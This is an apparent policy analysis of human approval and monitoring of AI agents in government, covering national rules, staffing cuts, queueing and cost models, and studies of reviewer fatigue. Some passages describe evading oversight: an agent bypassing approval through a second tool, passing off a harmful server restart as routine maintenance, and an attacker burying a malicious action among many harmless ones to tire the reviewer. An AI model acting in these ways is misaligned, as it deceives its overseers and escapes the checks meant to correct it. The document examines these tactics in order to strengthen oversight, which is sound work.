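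Australian departments have more choice because the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) requires "a human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop governance model". Its introduction to the addendum gives human-on-the-loop as an example of suitable oversight, so an administrator could watch the agent restart the server without approving the command first. For irreversible or high-risk actions, the addendum calls for processes that let people intervene, but these need not make the agent wait for approval. The DTA's design criteria list approvals for high-impact tools and human review at decision points under "Agencies should".

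Watching the agent is a weak safeguard when it restarts a server, because the service goes down within seconds of the command. An administrator who notices can stop the agent's next step but cannot prevent the interruption. Automatic rollback, which the design criteria list under "Agencies must", would be more useful because it could restore the previous version if the server failed to start.

The Government of Western Australia has a stricter rule on AI tools and agents. *ADR 011* (2026), accepted in July, requires explicit human approval for high-impact actions and warns against letting AI take "consequential, privileged, or hard-to-reverse action" without the required approval. Restarting a server normally requires administrator rights, so it is a privileged action even if it does no harm. An administrator can easily check whether an action is privileged by looking up which rights the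 command needs, but has to estimate the damage it might do.

Under the US memorandum, the need for human approval depends on whether the agent's work is high-impact. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for an action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's rights, critical infrastructure or access to critical government services. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide on benefits, detect benefit fraud or set penalties, but it doesn't list routine server maintenance. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a server restart is high-impact, because it might interrupt a service for only ten minutes, but a failed restart might leave thousands of people without their payments.

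If the first official prevails, the memorandum requires no human oversight of the restart. Otherwise the agency must provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The agency could satisfy this with either prior approval or monitoring. The memorandum allows for some safety mechanisms that must act without waiting for a person. Software that isolates an infected computer at night could be one of these, but the restart can wait for an administrator.

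Article 14 of the AI Act probably wouldn't cover the patching agent. The Act treats systems that decide who is eligible for essential public benefits as high-risk, but updating the server is a different task. If the article did apply, the agent's developer would have to design it so that people could understand its limits, override it and stop it. The article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd), where two people must normally confirm the result.

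| Document | Status | Must a person approve the restart? | What the agency has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cyber agencies | Advice | Yes, if an error would be costly | Whether the agent should work on this server at all |
| Canada | Advice | Yes, unless the impact is low and reversal trivial | Whether the exception applies |
| Australia | "Best practice guidance" with criteria worded as "must" | Not necessarily | Whether a person approves or monitors |
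| United States | Binding on federal agencies | Only if the use is high-impact and the agency chooses approval | Whether the use is high-impact and what oversight suits it |
| EU, Article 14 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Probably not | Whether the system is high-risk |

### Who decides which actions need approval?

The cyber agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. In the patching job, an administrator could put the restart command on a list in the harness, which would then hold the command for approval even if the agent classed it as minor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. The agent may therefore request approvals beyond those the list requires, but it may not skip any that are required.

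The guidance is less clear about whether a separate AI model, such as Anthropic's classifier, may make the decision. The six agencies recommend that a second agent check new tasks against policy. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A classifier could therefore decide on many ordinary commands, as long as the operators had determined which actions it must pass to a person.

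A US agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular high-impact AI system if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, unless the law or government policy prevents this.

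Pilot projects are exempt without a waiver if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The agency should judge a pilot's scale by the number of people it could harm. For example, a mistake by an agent that patches a single server could affect every claimant if that server processes all their payments.

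The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the law and government-wide policy allow it. MeriTalk reports that the department has kept its ban on relying solely on AI to deny benefits or impose civil penalties, but the officer could waive that ban too.

### Do agencies have to test their reviewers?

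None of the five documents requires an agency to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. The US memorandum comes closest, requiring agencies to provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who operate high-impact AI, tailored to the system they use. An agency could meet this requirement by testing its administrators with planted requests. A short quiz after a training course would presumably also qualify, but it wouldn't show whether they catch errors at work.

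The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular tests of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including human approval. A tester might find that the agent can restart the server without approval by using a second tool. This would reveal a gap in the system but wouldn't test the administrator's judgement. To test that, the tester could also have the agent describe a harmful restart as routine maintenance and see whether the administrator approves it. The guidance doesn't specify which kind of test it recommends.

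The Government of Canada advises watching for staff who rely too much on the agent, and occasionally having experts do the agent's work by hand for comparison. An administrator who patches a server without help may discover that the agent has been skipping a step. The comparison can also show that the experts need practice, but it doesn't measure how often a busy reviewer would have noticed the missing step. The government also suggests recording how long it takes to pause an agent and fix a problem. This tests the third condition for a working checkpoint, that people can act in time.

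Australian departments must test how agents cope with unexpected inputs and how they interact with tools, memory and their environment. The Digital Transformation Agency says departments should even time how long an agent takes to retrieve information from memory. The agency acknowledges that these systems rely on people to intervene when necessary, but the tests don't include those people.

Western Australia requires agencies to keep evidence of human approvals, and also lists records of denials. These records can prove that an administrator approved the restart, but not that they would have refused a dangerous one. Article 14 addresses this problem more directly by requiring developers to help the people in charge stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy and isn't evidence that they catch errors.

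### Green's argument against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some required that staff be free to depart from the computer's advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

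Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He then argues that the policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency can defend an inaccurate or controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person for missing an error they had little chance of catching.

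His remedy puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve its use. None of the five documents goes this far. The US memorandum requires an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, but this reviewer works for the same agency.

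The evidence from Michigan and from Anthropic's experiment supports the first part of Green's argument, although the testers' low catch rate was for commands, not decisions about people. The second part is harder to establish because it depends on what an agency would have done without a rule requiring human review. Weak review does harm if the promise of it persuades an agency to use a system it would otherwise have rejected, but it may prevent some errors if the agency would have used the system anyway. Michigan's agency let the computer make most fraud findings alone, so it didn't need the promise of human review to justify using the system.

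Recent US advice on hiring is a better example of what worries Green, because it lets human review replace other safeguards. According to ExecutiveGov, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that an AI output generally isn't the "principal basis" for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. Under this interpretation, an agency can usually screen résumés with AI without meeting the requirements for high-impact systems, which include testing before use and an impact assessment.

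The personnel office's condition is demanding, because officials must review the applicant's record and not just the AI's summary of it. But as reported, it includes no check that they do, and an official with 300 applications has a strong reason to read only the summaries. Under the Office of Management and Budget's own memorandum, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The exemption is therefore justified only if the official actually forms an independent judgement.

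An agency that handles unemployment benefits might try the same argument for fraud findings that an investigator signs. The memorandum presumes such uses are high-impact, so the agency would at least have to explain in writing why its own use was not. But a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS might not be covered, because the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

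### Responsibility and appeals

Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. It makes someone responsible for the system and gives people harmed by a decision someone to appeal to. These are good reasons to involve a person even if that person misses many errors.

Whether assigning responsibility helps depends on who receives it. The Government of Canada says a designated human owner is always accountable for an agent, and that the department should pause or transfer the agent if that person leaves. The US memorandum requires an official to sign to accept a high-impact system's risks. Both give responsibility to someone who can presumably change the system or refuse to use it, which largely avoids Green's concern that a reviewer will take the blame for faults in a system they didn't choose. The cyber agencies want organisations to assign responsibility clearly, but don't say whether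 it belongs to the administrator who approved the restart or the manager who decided to use the agent.

In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that a reviewer can satisfy a formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. He wants agencies to decide before they use AI who can suspend it and who answers for its failures. That is useful but not sufficient, since the director of Michigan's agency had the power to switch off the automatic fraud findings and did so only after 22 months.

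Appeals can correct errors that reviewers miss. Under the US memorandum, people affected by a high-impact system must have access to "a timely human review" and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. In Michigan, judges upheld few of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, but some claimants learned of the findings against them too late to appeal, and each successful appeal corrected only one person's case. Appeals would protect more people if agencies had to investigate the system whenever judges overturned an unusual number of its decisions. These investigations would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants, though only after people had been harmed.

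Appeals are of little use if the payment server fails to restart. A claimant whose money doesn't arrive on Friday needs it that day and has no decision about their case to appeal. The agency can protect claimants only by having someone check the restart beforehand and by making sure it can restore the server or pay people another way.

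## US agencies short of reviewers, and what approval costs in speed

US rules let agencies choose between approving an agent's actions and monitoring them, and officials disagree about whether a human should always be involved. At an event in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department said keeping a human in the loop all the time was "untenable" given recent cuts. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said a human must always be there.

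### Rojas, Phogat and the auditors

Rojas, who manages IT programmes and leads on security at his department, said it lacked the staff and contract support to keep a human in the loop, according to FedScoop. He would rather have AI tools do the work and report back.

As conditions for this, he said an agent should have a minimal role and minimal privileges. It should run without a person only if the agency manages risk well, has analysed its networks and has a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the internet. MeriTalk (2026) also reports that he wouldn't give an agent his own access rights. His department also trains its employees, vets AI tools, requires more than a password to log in and monitors its networks continuously.

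Phogat, who advises CBP's chief information officer, said the "human has always to be in the loop." He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences. He wants agencies to use only approved models, stop personal and law enforcement data from leaving their networks through AI tools, and define policies and workflows before they start.

The two positions may be closer than they sound. Rojas describes people "on the loop", who monitor the agent and read its reports. Phogat says "in the loop", but neither news report makes clear whether he wants a person to approve every action or only the important ones. If he means only the important ones, both agencies could use much the same system, since the two men's safeguards don't conflict.

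Minimal privileges would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but they don't help when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. An agent that may update farm payments can enter a wrong amount without exceeding its privileges. Monitoring also needs people, as the unanswered alerts at Ireland's health service showed. Unless software can stop the agent automatically, Rojas's plan moves part of the staff shortage from approval to monitoring. At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal suggested partly remedying this with a gateway outside the agent that monitors its inputs and outputs and can cut off its access. He also wants the employees responsible for an agent to have a "kill switch".

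Nick Marinos, who heads IT and cyber security work at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, holds a view closer to Phogat's. According to ExecutiveGov, he thinks human involvement remains necessary, particularly as agencies automate more of their cyber security. He argued that many risks still need a person to resolve them, and that an automated system using inaccurate or incomplete data could make decisions that create new vulnerabilities. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but not necessarily to have them approve each action.

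His colleague Jennifer Franks, the GAO's acting chief technology officer, sounded more like Rojas. In FedScoop's *GAO cyber chief eyes workforce investments as watchdog does more with less*, she echoed another speaker's comment that agencies may not always "have a human in the loop" and said her office had fewer resources than before.

### How short of staff are they?

The federal workforce shrank by 10.3 per cent in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (2026). The Agriculture Department shrank by 20.9 per cent, from 91,047 employees to 72,049, while CBP grew by 1.5 per cent, to 67,587. Phogat may insist on human oversight because his agency still has enough staff for it.

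However, total headcount is a poor measure of how many people can review an agent's work. The number of federal IT managers fell by 13,986 in the same year. Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) lists Agriculture and Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, among the six departments and agencies that lost the most IT management staff. Phogat's agency may therefore also be short of reviewers, even though it has more employees overall.

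Counts of the departures vary with the jobs they include. Nextgov reports more than 19,500 in technology, data and telecommunications, while MeriTalk reports 17,074 in IT and telecommunications. About half of the people in MeriTalk's count, including 643 at Agriculture, left under a programme that paid them until their agreed resignation date. By February 2026, the six hardest-hit agencies were all advertising IT jobs again, but new administrators need time to learn a system before they can judge what an AI agent is doing to it. Agencies also have fewer people in training, as the share of federal workers with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2 to 10.3 per cent.

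The offices that set the rules for AI are short of staff too. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring. The division develops guidance and doesn't approve agents' actions, so its vacancies are weak evidence about the number of reviewers. But they suggest a department can speed up its use of AI without providing the staff to oversee it. Canada's advice on resourcing oversight addresses this problem.

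These figures support Rojas's claim that people are scarce. Whether approval is untenable also depends on how many approvals an agent needs and how long each one takes.

### What approval does to an agent's speed

The numbers in this example are invented. A task takes a person 240 minutes. An agent does it in 200 actions of three seconds each, so it takes 10 minutes and is 24 times faster.

An agent might take 10 minutes to complete a 200-action task that takes a person four hours. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each action, the task takes 110 minutes, which is only 2.2 times as fast as doing it by hand. If rules or a classifier select ten actions for approval and the rest run without it, the task takes 15 minutes, which is 16 times as fast.

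If a person still approved everything, the work could go at most 2.4 times faster, even if the agent acted instantly, because the 200 approvals would take 100 minutes. With ten approvals, the limit would be 48 times.

Rojas's objection is more about staff time than speed. Suppose an agency has 100 such tasks a month. Doing them by hand would take 400 hours. Approving every action would take 167 hours, about one full-time job, while approving ten actions per task would take a little over eight hours. An agency that has lost a fifth of its staff could reasonably say it can't spare 167 hours a month, but it would be harder to say that about eight.

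Thirty seconds is plausible for reviewing a simple request because it falls within the range of median times in the volunteer study of approval screens. Reviewing a request to delete a production database should take far longer. The time saved by asking about only ten actions is worthwhile only if they are the right ten, because nobody reviews the other 190.

### Waiting for a busy reviewer

So far, the example assumes that the reviewer is free whenever the agent asks. In practice, one person may review requests from many agents, and each request has to wait its turn. In a simple queue, the average time from request to decision is:

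time per request = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's working time spent on reviews. At 90 per cent utilisation, if a review takes 30 seconds on average, each request takes an average of 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 300 seconds, of which 270 are waiting. Ten approvals then add 50 minutes, so the task takes 60 minutes and the agent is only four times faster than a person.

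| Reviewer's utilisation | Time per request | Task with ten approvals | Compared with 240 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always free | 30 seconds | 15 minutes | 16 times faster |
| 50% | 60 seconds | 20 minutes | 12 times faster |
| 80% | 150 seconds | 35 minutes | 6.9 times faster |
| 90% | 300 seconds | 60 minutes | 4 times faster |
| 95% | 600 seconds | 110 minutes | 2.2 times faster |
| 98% | 1,500 seconds | 260 minutes | Slightly slower |

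The wait rises so steeply because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. Ten approvals from a reviewer who is busy 95 per cent of the time take as long as 200 approvals from one who is always free. If the reviewer who is busy 90 per cent of the time had to approve all 200 actions, the task would take almost 17 hours.

The formula assumes that one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive. It also assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The result is a long-run average and applies only if utilisation is below 100 per cent. Above that, the queue keeps growing.

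Real waits can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the waiting time would halve and the task would take about 38 minutes instead of 60. The formula also overstates the wait if only a few agents share the reviewer, because an agent that is waiting makes no new requests. Waits are longer when requests come in bursts, for example when an agency starts all its agents at 9 a.m. The formula also leaves out nights. A request made at 6 p.m. may wait 14 hours, although a person doing the task by hand would also stop overnight.

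Staff cuts can greatly increase delays in such a queue. If two reviewers share the requests and each is busy 45 per cent of the time, a request takes about 38 seconds on average and the task takes about 16 minutes. A manager who sees that both are idle more than half the time might cut one. The remaining reviewer would then be busy 90 per cent of the time, and the task would take an hour.

An agency should therefore leave its reviewers some spare time. It could give them other work they can interrupt, but people who divide their attention check automated systems less carefully. Reviewers with long queues may also hurry. That would shorten the wait, which looks like an improvement unless the agency also measures how many harmful actions they approve.

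### When a check is worth its cost

Approving an action makes sense if the harm it prevents is greater than what it costs:

value of a check = (probability of harm × catch rate × loss) − (review time + delay + wrongful refusals)

To add these up, the agency has to express them all in money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 10,000 commands of a certain type does $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 per command, so a reviewer who stops half of the harmful ones saves an average of $5 per command. A 30-second review costs 50 cents at $60 an hour, and the agent's five-minute wait costs the agency $1. The reviewer also wrongly refuses one harmless command in 100, and each refusal costs $20 to sort out, which averages 20 cents per command. The costs total $1.70, so the review saves the agency a net $3.30 per command.

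With the same costs, the reviewer has to catch at least 17 per cent of harmful commands for the check to cover its cost. The testers in Anthropic's experiment reached about that rate only early in a session. At their later rate of about 5 per cent, the agency would lose $1.20 per check.

If a classifier screens the commands first, the cost of human review should be compared only with the harm that remains. A classifier that blocks 89 per cent of the harmful commands reduces the expected damage from $10 to $1.10 per command. Even a perfect reviewer could then save no more than $1.10 per command, and each review costs $1.70, so having a person approve all of these commands as well would not be worthwhile.

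The result is very different for rare, destructive actions. Suppose one in 100 requests to delete a production volume is a mistake, and each mistake costs $1 million. Having two people spend 20 minutes each reviewing a request costs $40. If they stop half of the mistakes, review saves an average of $5,000 per request, so the delay would have to cost nearly that much to outweigh the benefit.

Bill English, chief information officer at the General Services Administration's inspector general's office, advises moving quickly with AI in low-risk areas and cautiously in those that affect citizens (MeriTalk, *GSA OIG's English Calls for Continuous AI Risk Management Across Government*). He expects the biggest near-term benefits from back-office work such as summarising case files and drafting procurement language.

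The formula is hard to use because an agency rarely knows the probability of an event that has never happened to it, and it may underestimate a loss that falls on someone else. If Michigan's unemployment agency had counted only its own losses, human review would have looked like an expense with almost no benefit. The loss has to include the seized tax refunds and other harm to claimants. Delay can also do more harm than it appears to, since a server waiting for a security update remains open to attack.

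The calculation is useful even when the numbers are uncertain, because it shows which ones matter. A reviewer's wages are small relative to the value of checking a deletion, but they matter much more when the command is routine. The law may also require a person to make certain decisions regardless of the result.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The value formula uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as the agent asks for approval more often. If so, each unnecessary request makes the reviewer slightly worse at judging the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, models this effect. In the model, reviewers tire, so past a certain point they catch less when the agent asks more often.

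Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 to be blocked. A guard that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests.

The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches the reviewer's capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a catch rate of 50 per cent at the 50th request and 20 per cent from the 65th onwards.

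Two kinds of error pull in opposite directions. If the guard asks rarely, it lets dangerous actions run without review. If it asks often, the tired reviewer approves them. The best threshold lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that got through at that threshold | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
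|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more actions for review can reduce the number of dangerous ones caught, even though a tired reviewer still catches one in five. The extra requests are mostly harmless, and they tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Suppose 22 of 125 actions are dangerous, and the guard sends 80 actions for review, including 20 of the dangerous ones, evenly spread. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches about 13 of those 20. If the guard sends all 125, the reviewer sees all 22 dangerous actions but catches only about 11.

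An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, sending fewer routine actions for review made this attack harder but didn't prevent it. With a guard that sent 88 per cent of them, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26 per cent, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the reviewer was just as tired and the attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time.

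This result comes from a model, not a human trial. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires and acknowledges that the best threshold follows directly from that assumption. Turan credits the idea to earlier work that modelled tired experts and limits on their workload.

Some of the model's assumptions don't fit an agency. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue, whereas real people make mistakes from the start and can take a break. Turan counted two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, because the set was deliberately made up mostly of hard cases. The labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model judge the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" one rated 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. An agency therefore shouldn't aim to review 64 per cent of actions on the basis of this model.

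The falling catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with a reviewer who tires, but it isn't enough to confirm Turan's conclusion. A person whose catch rate has fallen still catches some dangerous commands in each extra hour of reviewing. To find out whether reviewers would catch more in total if they received fewer requests, researchers would have to randomly assign them different numbers of harmless requests along with the same harmful ones. Turan proposes a human study to measure how reviewers tire.

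The guard in the model also cannot refuse an action. It can only let the action run or send it to the reviewer. A guard that could refuse clearly forbidden actions would send the reviewer fewer requests without increasing the risk.

### A company that doubled its output

There is better evidence of what happens to reviewers when AI gives them more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

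The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12 per cent when a developer first used the tools, then kept growing as they used them more. Anthropic's figure of 25 per cent more pull requests from users of auto mode is within this range, though it comes from a weaker comparison.

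Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and some other methods gave smaller estimates. The researchers found little sign that developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces or worked much longer hours. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Each reviewer's workload probably more than doubled, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

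The company coped mainly by moving reviews to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since some changes need none, but reviewers who had time for twice as many careful reviews would probably have commented more often.

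Careful review also remained slower than before. Before the rapid increase, 90 per cent of pull requests with a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer pull requests went through careful review. The slower reviews fit the queue calculation, in which waits grow quickly as reviewers run out of spare time, although He and colleagues didn't measure how busy the reviewers were.

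The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may be because many of the human reviews the company gave up had not been catching much. But these measures miss security flaws and errors that take months to appear, so they are weak evidence that an agency could safely do the same. A software company can also undo most bad changes, while a benefits agency can't easily recover thousands of wrong payments.

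AI reviewers alone may not make up for an agency's lost staff. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company. Those who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and the people with the most to review may have been the most likely to try AI.

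Of the developers, 71 per cent said they now concentrate more on design and intent, and 56 per cent said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. They found it most helpful when their organisation gave reviewers time and support, and when authors did more checking before asking for a review. An agency could apply the second idea to AI agents by having software verify the backup, the recipient and the affected records before a request reaches a person. This would shorten the queue by making each review quicker and reducing the number of requests.

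### Time saved in government

There is much less government data on time saved. Gray Barrett, who works on AI training at the State Department, estimates that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, according to FedScoop. That would be enough time for 240 approvals of 30 seconds each. But this is an official's estimate for a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how much time an agent that changes records or restarts servers would save.

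He and colleagues also cite a public-sector study by Stray and colleagues, which found no significant change in developers' productivity when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The age of an agency's software may matter too. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Many government systems date from long before 2022. An agency that expects an agent to work 24 times faster than its staff may therefore find the agent much slower than planned, even before approvals add any delay.

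None of this evidence compares a government task with and without human approval, so it doesn't show how much time an agency would lose by following Phogat's approach or gain by following Rojas's.

The tools may also become more expensive. The GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory prices expire, according to ExecutiveGov. At the software company, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month within nine months. Agencies that cut reviewers to pay for AI agents could end up without enough money for either.

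Before deciding how much approval to require, an agency could run its own trial to measure how much time approval takes. It could take 60 routine maintenance jobs on test servers and randomly assign 20 to run without approval, 20 with approval of selected actions and 20 with approval of every action. For each job, it would record how long the work took, how much of that time the agent spent waiting and how many minutes the reviewers needed. It should also plant some harmful requests, because otherwise reviewers who approve everything immediately would look the most efficient. Reviewers should keep their usual workload during the trial, since reviewers with nothing else to do would respond unrealistically fast.
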